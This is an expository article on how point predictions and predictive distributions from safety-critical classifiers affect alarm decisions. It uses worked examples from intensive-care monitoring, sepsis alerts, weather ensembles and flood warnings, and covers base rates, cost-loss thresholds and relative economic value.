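# Predictive distributions and point predictions in safety-critical classifiers: effects on alarms and decisions

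## From a classifier's output to an alarm

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of categories. Training adjusts its parameters to fit examples whose categories are already known. In safety-critical uses the categories are usually "hazard" and "harmless", and the answer leads to an action, such as sending a nurse to a bedside, warning a town of a flood, shutting down a fusion reactor or braking a car. The classifier can output a point prediction, which is a single answer from one fitted model, or a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible outcome given the input and the training data. Point predictions are simpler to build and to act on, but critics object that a borderline case and a clear one can produce the same output, so the person who receives the alarm cannot tell them apart.

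Most classifiers compute numbers before they assign a label. *A Decision Theoretic Approach To Optimizing Machine Learning Decisions with Prediction Uncertainty* (Field and Darling, 2022) describes the usual steps. The classifier takes in a list of features (for a patient, perhaps age, heart rate and laboratory values) and returns one number per category, all adding up to one. With two categories, it chooses the label by comparing one of the numbers with a threshold, usually 1/2. With more than two, it picks the category with the largest number. Someone who sees only the label cannot recover the numbers.

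### Four outputs for one patient

The running example is an intensive-care monitor, with made-up numbers. Suppose a ward has five fitted models that estimate a patient's probability of dying before discharge and perform about equally well on past records. The ward has installed one at the bedside, with an alarm threshold of 0.20. For patient A, the five models give 0.29, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.31, and the installed one gives 0.30. For patient B, they give 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60, and the installed one gives 0.10.

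| Output | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Label | alarm | no alarm |
| Plug-in probability | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Averaged probability | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Averaged probability with its spread | 0.30, models from 0.29 to 0.31 | 0.30, models from 0.05 to 0.60 |

The nurse can learn from the label only whether the installed model's output reaches 0.20. The plug-in probability is that output, treated as though the model's parameters were known exactly. The averaged probability, or posterior predictive, is the mean of the probabilities given by many models that fit the data. The spread is how much those probabilities differ for a single patient. A nurse who saw only the averaged probability could not tell the two patients apart.

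Patient B is a realistic case. In *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) trained 200 neural networks to predict death in hospital, using a database of 46,520 intensive-care patients. The networks differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. They performed almost equally well on the usual summary measures. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, averaged 0.862 on test patients, with a standard deviation of 0.003 across the networks. Yet for some patients the predicted probabilities differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points. The researchers then gave each network its own threshold, set so that it would catch 70% of deaths. The resulting decisions agreed for one patient but split for another.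 A hospital that chose a single network by its test score could have picked nearly any of the 200, and so could have got either decision for the second patient.

### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

A probability in the middle of the scale can have two different causes. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, while model (epistemic) uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right. More training data would reduce model uncertainty but would not remove data uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a standard introduction to the technical literature.

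Senge, Bösner and colleagues, in *Reliable Classification*, use coins to explain the difference between data uncertainty and model uncertainty. If a forecaster knows that a coin is fair, the probability of heads is 1/2, and the remaining uncertainty is data uncertainty because more tosses won't improve the forecast of the next one. If the forecaster knows nothing about the coin, so that every bias from "always tails" to "always heads" is equally plausible, the averaged probability of heads is again 1/2. But the forecaster would learn a good deal from a few dozen tosses of this coin, which would reduce the model uncertainty.

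For a yes/no outcome the split has an exact form. Write *p* for the probability from one model and *m* for the average of *p* over the models. Then

*m*(1 − *m*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*

The left side measures the total uncertainty about the outcome, the average on the right is the part due to the data, and the variance is the part due to the model. For patient A the sum is 0.21 = 0.21 + 0.00, to two decimals. For patient B it is 0.21 = 0.167 + 0.043. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) applies the same identity to groups of images instead of groups of models. In its example, a classifier predicts 50:50 between vase and faces for every image in two sets. One set contains Rubin figures, drawings that anyone can see as either a vase or two faces. The other mixes clear vases with clear faces, and the classifier has had too little data to tell them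 apart. The variance is zero in the ambiguous set and 1/4, the largest possible value, in the mixed one.

Both quantities depend on how the monitor is built. Data uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of measurements, and *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring an additional feature can reduce it. A blood test result, for example, might make patient A much less ambiguous. The spread depends on which models are compared. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) used different models to repeatedly estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant for the same 100 patients. When they changed only the random sample of training patients, the range that held 95% of a patient's estimates was 0.22 wide on average with 400 training patients and 0.04 with 10,000. Model uncertainty should shrink like this as training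 data increases. But when they also varied the type of model, the way of measuring the tumour and the hospital that supplied the data, which made 59,400 models in all, the range with 10,000 training patients was 0.39 wide on average and 0.99 for one patient.

Malignancy was common among these patients (37%), and Barreñada and colleagues note that ranges would be narrower for a rare event. They also trained on synthetic records modelled on real ones to get samples that large. Still, the result means that a narrow spread can simply reflect a narrow choice of models. *Position* (2025), a critique of current methods, adds that many of them capture only the variation that comes from the training procedure. The 200 mortality networks, for example, differed only in their seed, so even a gap of 57.5 points probably leaves out some model uncertainty.

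### Three comparisons

The four outputs allow three comparisons, and an argument that settles one of them may have no bearing on the others.

When a system compares a score with a fixed threshold and passes on only the result, the user gets a label and loses the information a probability would give. The difference between a label and a probability can blur, as it does in the Epic Sepsis Model, part of a widely used hospital records system. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and version 2 of the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. An alert appears when the score passes a threshold chosen by the hospital. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, explain that a higher score means a higher risk but that the score is not itself a probability. A doctor who sees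 a score of 25 cannot tell from it whether the patient's risk is 25% or 5%. In the terms used here, the model makes point predictions, even though its output is a number.

A plug-in probability and an averaged one can lead to different decisions. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 0.05. The fitted equation gives a plug-in risk of 0.051, which favours the biopsy, but the mean over plausible versions of the equation is 0.047, which does not. The difference of 0.004 reverses the decision only because his estimated risk is so close to his threshold.

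Riley and colleagues describe the output of CRASH, a tool for patients with brain injuries. It estimates a 54-year-old's risk of death or severe disability at 0.59, with an interval from 0.477 to 0.693. IMPACT, another tool for the same kind of injury, gives only a single number. Riley and colleagues want models to report intervals, but they do not want doctors to show them to every patient by default, and they acknowledge that other specialists argue against presenting them at all. People on either side of that debate can still think that the 0.59 itself should come from averaging.

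Many disputes about uncertainty in alarms come from confusing these comparisons. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, shows that a decision-maker who wants the best outcome on average, and whose modelling assumptions are right, needs only the averaged probability to choose an action. Dusenberry and colleagues write that giving a physician the average without its variance is likely to do harm. I think these claims answer different questions, though they seem to disagree about whether model uncertainty matters.

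Simeone's result concerns an immediate choice from a fixed set of actions, while Dusenberry and colleagues consider a physician who can look more closely before deciding.

Field and Darling retrain a classifier many times and treat the share of retrained models that would choose a category as the probability of that category. For patient B, three of the five models lie above the threshold of 0.20, so this rule would put the risk of death at 0.60, twice the averaged probability. In their own example with three categories, the shares are 0.47, 0.16 and 0.37, while the averages are 0.40, 0.24 and 0.36, a difference they note. The share of models on one side of a threshold is useful for describing the spread, but it is a poor estimate of how often the hazard will occur.

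### False alarms, misses and the base rate

Whatever the classifier's output, an alarm system either sounds or stays silent. Sounding in a harmless case is a false alarm, and staying silent in a hazardous one is a miss. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm. Alarm precision, known in medicine as positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that occur in hazardous cases. People often confuse the two, but a system can have a very low false-alarm rate and still have very low precision.

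The reason is the base rate, the share of cases in which the hazard is present. If a hazard is present in 1 case out of 1,000, and a classifier detects 95% of hazards with a false-alarm rate of 2%, the counts for 100,000 cases are as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Of 2,093 alarms, 95 are real, so precision is about 4.5%, with 21 false alarms for each real one. Catching all 100 hazards would raise precision only to 4.8%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to nearly 49%. The odds that an alarm is real equal the odds of the hazard beforehand (here 1 to 999) multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate (here 47.5).

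Hospital figures follow the same arithmetic. Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 of the Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. It detected 62% of the sepsis cases with a false-alarm rate of 12.4%, and 14.5% of its alarms were real. Version 1 had a far lower false-alarm rate, 4.7%, in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, which covered 145,885 visits to two emergency departments. Its precision was nevertheless only 7.6%, in part because it detected just 14.7% of cases. (The two studies used different time windows, so the comparison is rough.)

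A classifier's precision also changes when it moves to a setting with a different base rate. *Artificial intelligence in sepsis early prediction and diagnosis using unstructured data* includes a simulation of one sepsis algorithm in different hospitals. About 8% of alarms are real where 1.8% of patients have sepsis, and about 40% are real where 12% have it. Many sepsis studies develop their algorithms on data sets in which up to half of the patients have the condition. By the odds formula, this algorithm's precision would be roughly 83% on a data set where half the patients have sepsis, much higher than a ward would see. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* avoided this problem. Its trial had a 1:1 design, so it measured the burden of alarms only in a separate group of patients.

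Precision also depends on what counts as a case. The 14.5% for version 2 of the Epic model treats each hospital stay as one case. When Tuttle and colleagues instead judged each prediction made during a stay by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, precision fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The second figure is probably closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience.

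Readers of a published "false alarm" figure therefore need to check its denominator. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from 77 intensive-care beds for a month and counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% of them false. Because that figure is a share of alarms, it corresponds to a precision of 11.2%. It doesn't measure how often a harmless stretch of heartbeat triggers an alarm. A newer review of ward monitors, *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, found "false alert rates" above 40% in 7 of the 12 studies that reported one. *From perception to response*, another review of such monitors, recommends that studies publish the numerator and denominator of any predictive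 value and how they decided which alerts were true.

A probability can account for the base rate before any alarm sounds if the classifier is well calibrated. This means that among all the cases to which it gives a probability of 5%, the hazard occurs in 5%, and likewise for every other probability. A calibrated probability can still be uninformative. As Simeone points out, a classifier that ignored its input and gave every patient the base rate would be perfectly calibrated. Calibration also does not settle what to believe about one patient. The 200 mortality networks were well calibrated overall, but their predictions for a single person differed by up to 57.5 percentage points.

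## Choosing when to alarm by expected cost

Whether to sound an alarm depends on the costs of a false alarm and a miss as well as on the calibrated probability. The standard rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. With only two actions, alarm and silence, this means sounding the alarm when the probability exceeds a threshold.

### The alarm threshold

Suppose a false alarm costs C_FA, a miss costs C_miss, and correct decisions cost nothing.

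| | Hazard | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0 | C_FA |
| No alarm | C_miss | 0 |

If the probability of hazard is *p*, an alarm is false with probability 1 − *p*, so it costs (1 − *p*) × C_FA on average. Silence costs *p* × C_miss on average. The alarm is the cheaper choice when *p* × C_miss is larger than (1 − *p*) × C_FA, which rearranges to

*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the alarm threshold, which depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/5, the 0.20 that the ward uses. With a false alarm counted as 1 and a miss as 4, patient A, whose risk is 0.30, has an expected cost of 0.70 with an alarm and 1.20 without one. For patient B, the installed model's probability of 0.10 gives silence the lower expected cost, 0.40 against 0.90. The averaged probability of 0.30 gives the alarm the lower expected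 cost, as for patient A. The usual threshold of 1/2 is right only if a miss costs the same as a false alarm.

A system that follows this rule will still produce false alarms, and they may be the majority. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01. An alarm for a patient with a 2% risk is then worth sounding, even though 98 out of 100 such alarms will be false. So low alarm precision doesn't prove that a threshold is wrong. (The calculation does assume that every false alarm costs the same, which fails if staff respond more slowly after hearing many of them.)

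The same reasoning applies to more than two actions. In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) average each action's cost over the predictive distribution and choose the action with the lowest average. In one example, a farmer decides whether to protect plants from frost. Needless protection costs 3 and missed protection costs 7, so the farmer should protect the plants when the probability of frost exceeds about 0.3. In another, a wind-farm operator has eleven actions: switching off, or promising one of ten amounts of power. Adding a third action, such as ordering a test, to alarm and silence can create a second threshold.

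Few organisations know their costs this precisely. Raeth and Ludwig looked for weather-dependent decisions with published cost functions, found none, and made up plausible ones. They suggest that real cost functions may be commercially or politically sensitive. A fixed threshold still implies a cost ratio. A ward that alarms at 0.20 is acting as if a miss were four times as bad as a false alarm, even if nobody there has considered the ratio.

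### Cost and loss

Weather forecasters usually write the rule differently, using a cost–loss model that dates back to the early twentieth century. In this model, protective action costs *C* whether or not bad weather comes, and bad weather costs an unprotected user *L*.

| | Bad weather | No bad weather |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | *C* | *C* |
| Do not protect | *L* | 0 |

Protecting always costs *C*, and not protecting costs *p* × *L* on average. The user should therefore protect when *p* exceeds *C*/*L*, the cost/loss ratio.

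The two tables differ in the top left cell. A correct alarm on the ward was free, but a grower who covers an orchard pays for the covers even on a night when frost comes. Richardson (2003), in *Predictability and economic value*, gives a formula for any four costs, which can be put in words as

threshold = extra cost of acting when there is no hazard / (that extra cost + saving from acting when there is one)

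In the weather table the extra cost is *C* and the saving is *L* − *C*, so the threshold is *C*/*L*. The alarm formula gives the same threshold when C_FA = *C* and C_miss = *L* − *C*. Using *L* as C_miss instead can cause large errors when protection is expensive relative to the loss. If protection costs 4 and the loss is 5, the correct threshold is 0.80, but this mistake gives 0.44. If protection costs 1 and the loss is 100, the mistake hardly changes the threshold (0.0099 instead of 0.0100).

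Protection often prevents only part of a loss, and only that part belongs in the formula. Verkade and Werner (2011), in *Estimating the benefits of single value and probability forecasting for flood warning*, split flood damage into losses that a household can avoid after a warning and losses that it can't, such as damage to the walls. The unavoidable part is the same whether or not the household acts, so it cancels out. Suppose that moving furniture upstairs costs £500 and saves £5,000 of a £40,000 loss. The household should move it when the probability of a flood exceeds 500/5,000, or 0.10. Dividing by the whole loss would give a threshold of 0.0125, which is too low. Similarly, the harm from a missed sepsis case counts only to the extent that earlier treatment would have prevented it.

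Richardson also shows that the costs don't have to be in money. A user can rank the outcomes, give the best one a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, and then compare paying for protection with going without it. The threshold is the probability of disaster at which the user has no preference between the two. People who can't tolerate the worst outcome will choose protection at a lower probability than *C*/*L*. Richardson thinks most users are probably risk-averse in this way.

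### One label for many users

The ratio varies a great deal between users. Richardson collects values from earlier studies: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. If each user faces a 0.10 probability of damaging weather, the raisin grower and the orchardist should protect themselves, but the road authority should not. A forecaster who issues only a yes or a no, with "yes" meaning a probability above 0.5, would warn none of them. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 would help the raisin grower, but a road authority that followed the warnings would grit on many nights when gritting costs more than it saves. If the forecaster issues the probability instead, each user can compare it with their own ratio.

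Someone who receives only a label can follow it, always protect, or never protect. Following it is best when the user's ratio lies between the hazard's frequency after silence and its frequency after an alarm, which is the alarm precision. If the ratio is above the precision, even an alarm does not justify the cost of protecting. If it is below the frequency after silence, the user should protect even when no alarm sounds.

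In the earlier table of 100,000 cases, the classifier's precision was about 0.045, and a hazard followed in 5 of the 97,907 cases where it raised no alarm, a rate of about 0.00005. Its labels can therefore help users whose ratios are between 0.00005 and 0.045, but a user with the road authority's ratio of 0.125 would do better to ignore them.

### Relative economic value

Relative economic value measures how much a forecast saves a particular user, as a share of what a perfect forecast would save. It compares three average expenses. A user who knows only the base rate, *o*, will either always protect at a cost of *C* or never protect at an average cost of *oL*, whichever is cheaper. A user with a perfect forecast pays *C* only when the hazard is coming, which averages *oC*. A user who follows the real forecast pays *C* for every warning and *L* for every miss. Then

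*V* = (expense with base rate − expense with forecast) / (expense with base rate − expense with perfect forecast)

A value of 1 means the forecast is perfect, 0 means it is no better than knowing the base rate, and a negative value means the user would save money by ignoring it.

For the same classifier, *V* depends heavily on the user. Suppose each unprotected hazard causes a loss of 100 and protection costs 1. Over 100,000 cases with 100 hazards, never protecting costs 10,000 and a perfect forecast costs 100. Following the classifier costs 2,093 for its alarms and 500 for its five misses, so *V* = (10,000 − 2,593) / (10,000 − 100), or about 0.75. If protection costs 10 instead, following the classifier costs 21,430, more than twice as much as never protecting, and *V* falls to −1.27.

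Forecasters plot *V* against *C*/*L*. A yes/no forecast gives a single curve for all users, which peaks where *C*/*L* equals the base rate. Always protecting and never protecting have the same expected cost at that point, so the forecast is worth the most there. The height of the peak is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, here 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93. The curve falls on either side, reaching zero where *C*/*L* equals the event's frequency after a "no" forecast and where it equals the frequency after a "yes".

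A probability forecast has one such curve for every alarm threshold. If each user chooses the threshold that suits them best, the value they get from the forecast follows the upper edge of these curves.

Studies compute this upper edge in different ways. The evaluation of *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a system for forecasting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, tries every threshold and reports the highest value at each ratio. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) sets the threshold equal to the user's ratio. Searching for the best threshold afterwards can make a forecast with poorly calibrated probabilities look more useful than it is, since real users must choose their threshold in advance.

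### Rain forecasts for day five

Richardson applied the measure to forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The centre ran its weather model once from its best estimate of the current atmosphere, which gave a single "control" forecast, and many more times from slightly different starting conditions. The collection of runs is called an ensemble, and the share of runs in which an event occurs serves as the event's probability. Each run simulates one way the weather could turn out, so counting runs is a reasonable way to estimate probability, unlike counting votes among the ward's five models.

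The event, forecast five days ahead, was more than 1 mm of rain in 24 hours across the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. The control forecast helped only users with cost-loss ratios between about 0.2 and 0.6. Users with ratios near 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast. These limits imply that it rained after about 60% of the control's forecasts of rain and about 20% of its dry forecasts.

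The ensemble gave every user more value than the control did, and had positive value for a much wider range of ratios. This depended on users choosing their own thresholds. Richardson also plotted fixed thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and each suited only some users. Using one fixed threshold for everyone would therefore have lost much of the ensemble's benefit.

Rain above 20 mm in a day was rarer, with a base rate of about 0.02, and forecasts of it mostly benefited users with low ratios. The peak value was around 0.6, yet the Brier skill score, a standard measure of how accurate probabilities are, was only 0.06. Richardson explains that this score equals the share of the possible saving that users would make as a group if their ratios were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Hardly anyone with a ratio of 0.7 benefits from a forecast of a 2% event, so assuming an even spread makes the forecast look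 nearly useless. Many safety-critical alarms also involve rare hazards that do serious harm when missed, so an overall accuracy score could undervalue these alarms in the same way.

In *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, Richardson reports that ECMWF's ensemble is now as good at 9 to 10 days ahead as it was at 4 to 5 days in the late 1990s. He repeated the value comparison for seven-day forecasts of unusually warm air in the winter of 2021–22, and the 50-member ensemble again gave more value than the control, to a wider range of users.

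### Flood warnings near Glasgow

Verkade and Werner estimated how much flood warnings would be worth in pounds on the White Cart Water, a small river that floods homes in southern Glasgow. Its catchment covers 106 square kilometres and responds to rain in about three hours. The Scottish Environment Protection Agency must issue flood warnings at least three hours ahead. They compared no warnings, perfect warnings, and warnings based on either a yes/no forecast or a probability forecast.

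They first calculated the expected annual damage, which is the damage from floods of every size weighted by how likely each is in a year. Then they used relative economic value to scale between the damage without warnings and the damage with perfect ones:

damage with real warnings = damage without warnings − *V* × (damage without warnings − damage with perfect warnings)

Their version of *V* comes from Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2002), with one change. Floods are so rare that nearly every user's ratio exceeds the base rate, so Verkade and Werner left out the option of always protecting. If *h*, *m* and *f* are the numbers of hits, misses and false alarms, *o* is the number of floods (*h* + *m*) and *r* is the cost/loss ratio, then

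*V* = (*o* − (*h* + *f*)*r* − *m*) / (*o*(1 − *r*))

The yes/no system warned whenever the forecast water level exceeded 1.5 m, the level at which damage begins. For the probability system, Verkade and Werner took the same forecasts and added a range of likely errors, estimated from five years of past forecasts and observed levels. They tested both systems on 15,872 forecasts covering almost 11 years. Both systems used measured rainfall, but a working system would have to use forecast rainfall, so its errors would be larger.

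These are the counts for forecasts three hours ahead. The values in the last two columns come from putting the counts into the formula.

| Warn when | Floods caught | Floods missed | False alarms | *V* at *C*/*L* = 0.1 | *V* at *C*/*L* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| probability is at least 0.1 | 15 | 0 | 17 | 0.87 | −0.13 |
| probability is at least 0.3 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| probability is at least 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
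| probability is at least 0.7 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| forecast level exceeds 1.5 m | 6 | 9 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

The yes/no forecast performed the same as warning at a probability threshold of 0.7. This suits someone for whom protection is expensive, but a household with a ratio of 0.1 would lose more than half of the potential value. If the whole community had that ratio, warning at 0.1 would save about £4,600 a year more than the yes/no forecast. The same household would still get a value of 0.82 with a threshold of 0.3, so a rough idea of one's costs is enough to gain most of the benefit.

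With only 15 floods, a few different outcomes would change the table. Users with a ratio of 0.5 would have done better with a threshold of 0.3 than with a threshold equal to their ratio. This could be due to chance or poor calibration. Verkade and Werner did not check the calibration of their probabilities, and they gave each user the threshold that worked best in hindsight.

They also found that earlier warnings were not always better. Without warnings, the expected damage was £394,695 a year. Perfect warnings would reduce it by £10,566 with three hours' notice, £35,221 with four and £44,782 with five, before counting the cost of responding. A sixth hour would add nothing, because residents could not save any more of their belongings. But the forecasts were worse at six hours than at five. The yes/no system caught 8 floods, missed 6 and raised 2 false alarms at five hours, and caught 6,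 missed 9 and raised 3 false alarms at six. Based on these counts, users with a ratio of 0.2 would save a net amount of about £19,000 a year at five hours and £12,500 at six. Users with ratios above about 0.8 did best with only one hour's notice, because the one-hour forecasts produced no false alarms.

After the 2007 floods in England, the official review asked for an assessment of issuing warnings at a lower probability. Verkade and Werner point out that this may not be good for all users. A lower threshold for everyone would suit households that can protect themselves cheaply, but it would impose more false alarms on those who cannot.

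### Single forecasts with probabilities

Richardson's ensemble has two advantages over the control forecast. It contains information from extra model runs, and its users can choose a threshold. In the Glasgow study, both systems start from the same water-level forecast, so the probabilistic system's whole advantage comes from the choice of threshold. Verkade and Werner concede that warning at a different water level "may bring identical benefits". As long as a higher forecast always means a higher probability, every probability threshold corresponds to some water level, so a household with a low ratio could ask for a warning somewhat below 1.5 m. However, finding the right level for each household would require the same past records that produced the probabilities.

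Researchers have to give the single forecast its own probabilities and compare it with the ensemble again to learn what the extra runs contribute. *Estimating predictive hydrological uncertainty by dressing deterministic and ensemble forecasts* (Verkade, Brown and colleagues, 2017) did this for one location on the Meuse and three in the Rhine basin. The single forecast was one member of the ensemble, given a range of errors learned from past forecasts. The full ensemble had 16 members on the Meuse and 5 on the Rhine, each given a range of errors for the river model alone. The researchers expected the ensemble to be more skilful, but the two were about equally good on a set of measures that included relative economic value, with the ensemble slightly ahead. The ensemble's forecasts were narrower, but the probabilities from the single forecast generally matched observed frequencies better.

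This is the best-controlled test because the single run and the ensemble come from the same system. It suggests that most of the advantage in the simpler comparisons came from having a usable probability at all. The ensembles were small, though, and larger ones might have done better.

The extra runs mattered more in an American comparison. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* compares a 14-member ensemble with a single, more detailed forecast that needed about the same computing power. One day ahead, users with cost-loss ratios between 0.2 and 0.5 did better with the single forecast. From three days ahead onwards, all users did better with the ensemble.

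NOAA acknowledges that past errors could be used to turn the single forecast into probabilities too, but argues that this would not help everyone. Users whose ratio equals the precision of the single forecast's "yes" gain nothing from acting on it, and attaching the right probability to each "yes" does not change that. The ensemble still helps them because its runs agree on some days and scatter on others, which shows when a "yes" is more reliable than usual. NOAA's argument holds only if every "yes" gets the same probability. A method that also used how far the forecast lay beyond the limit would separate strong cases from weak ones, and these users could then benefit.

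*Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022) describes a method for turning single-valued forecasts into probability distributions. It takes past forecasts paired with their outcomes and finds the distributions that would have scored best on those pairs, with the only constraint that a higher forecast can't lead to a lower distribution. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) calls the result the best probabilistic forecast that anyone could construct from those data in hindsight under this constraint.

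Bülte, Horat and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models*, used this and other methods to add probabilities to Pangu-Weather, a neural network that gives a single forecast. The resulting forecasts improved on ECMWF's ensemble for up to five days ahead. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, tested how certain that result is for temperatures across Europe in 2022. Pangu-Weather with EasyUQ was significantly better up to about 100 hours ahead, the ECMWF ensemble was better beyond about 150 hours, and there was no significant difference in between. Pohle and colleagues also built an ensemble by adding random noise to Pangu-Weather's starting conditions. It did worse overall than both, so extra runs alone are not enough to make a good probability forecast.

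The researchers used the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a whole predictive distribution with the outcome. According to Richardson, this score amounts to the overall value for users with evenly spread cost-loss ratios, averaged over events of every severity, so it gives little information about the value for users with very low ratios. The test also probably favoured Pangu-Weather at short range, because EasyUQ had learned the typical errors at each location and the network started from the same data set that the researchers later used as the truth.

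### Machine-learned ensembles

Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) repeated the older comparison using neural networks in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*. They started with Aardvark Weather, a network that makes a single forecast directly from satellite, station and balloon measurements. To produce an ensemble, they added random variation to two of its parts, trained it further and ran it 49 times for each forecast. The events were unusually high or low temperature, wind or pressure, each with a base rate of about 0.1. One day ahead, the original network had positive value for users with cost-loss ratios from about 0.06 to 0.56, and the ensemble for ratios from 0.01 to 0.89. Ten days ahead, the peak value was 0.07 for the original and 0.32 for the ensemble.

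These gains again have more than one source. The original network made a single yes/no call that nobody had tuned, and the extra training made the ensemble's average forecast 11% more accurate. For temperature forecasts two to four days ahead at about 30 weather stations in the Pacific, the ensemble's average was up to 13% less accurate than the original forecast, but the ensemble still had the higher peak value. Better average accuracy can't explain that gain, but either the choice of threshold or the information in the extra runs could, since Almeida and colleagues did not convert the original forecast into probabilities.

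Some users were better off with the single forecast than with the ensemble. For strong winds at weather stations one day ahead, the ensemble had the higher peak value (0.34 against 0.23), but it was useful only for cost-loss ratios from 0.04 to 0.25, while the single forecast was useful from 0.08 to 0.28. A user with a ratio of 0.27 would therefore have benefited only from the single forecast. Beyond the first week, neither forecast had any value for strong winds.

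Users with very low ratios are the hardest to serve, and they matter most for hazards where a miss is a disaster. In *Probabilistic Transformers*, the machine-learned ensembles provided little value at ratios below 0.01 for rain, wind speed and upper-air pressure patterns. One likely reason is the small number of runs. When the probability is a share of 50 runs, the smallest value above zero is 0.02, so a user with a threshold of 0.005 can't tell whether a risk is just below or just above it. Richardson found in an idealised calculation that the Brier skill score hardly improves beyond 30 to 50 runs. But for an event with a base rate of 0.01 and users with mostly low ratios, several hundred runs could still add value.

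The more accurate of two ensembles may not lead to better decisions. Raeth and Ludwig compared ECMWF's ensemble with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learned one, on frost protection, heat protection and the wind-farm problem. They calculated what each simulated user would have paid and how well the forecast had predicted that expense. Some differences between the models appeared in these costs but not in the usual accuracy scores, and the better model could change between similar-looking tasks. They invented the costs, so the rankings may not apply to a real farm or power company, which would have to repeat the comparison with its own costs.

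## Why noisy inputs produce false alarms

A cost-based threshold works only if the probability compared with it is right, and noise in the input can make that probability badly wrong. Suppose engineers fit a classifier to clean readings, so it learns the probability of hazard for each true value of the input. In use, it receives sensor readings, each of which is the true value plus random error. If the classifier treats a reading as exact, it gives the probability of hazard for a case with that true value. But a high reading can also come from an ordinary case with an upward error. When hazards are rare, such errors can cause more alarms than the hazards do.

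### A worked example

Suppose a monitor takes one reading per patient. Among harmless cases the true value follows N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Among hazards it follows N(4,1), and the base rate is 1%. The odds of hazard at a true value *x* are then

odds = (1/99) × e^(4*x* − 8)

The odds of a hazard after a reading are the odds before it multiplied by how many times as common that reading is among hazards as among harmless cases. At *x* = 3 the odds are 0.55, a probability of 0.36. The monitor sounds at readings of 3 or more, and this threshold is best if a miss is 1.81 times as bad as a false alarm.

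Now suppose the sensor adds random error with variance 1. Readings from harmless cases follow N(0,2), readings from hazards follow N(4,2), and the correct odds at a reading *z* become

odds = (1/99) × e^(2*z* − 4)

At a reading of 3, the correct probability is now 0.07, but the classifier still gives 0.36. The monitor has to sound at a reading of 4 instead of 3 to keep the probability threshold at 0.36. The table shows the results for 100,000 cases, with a false alarm counted as 1 and a miss as 1.81.

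| | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean readings, alarm at 3 | 0.13% | 84% | 134 | 159 | 420 |
| Noisy readings, alarm at 3 | 1.7% | 76% | 1,678 | 240 | 2,110 |
| Noisy readings, alarm at 4 | 0.23% | 50% | 232 | 500 | 1,140 |
| No alarms | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 1,810 |

The noise multiplies the false alarms by more than twelve and cuts precision from 86% to 31%. The uncorrected monitor is then worse than no monitor. Moving the alarm point to 4 nearly halves the cost, although the monitor misses 260 more hazards.

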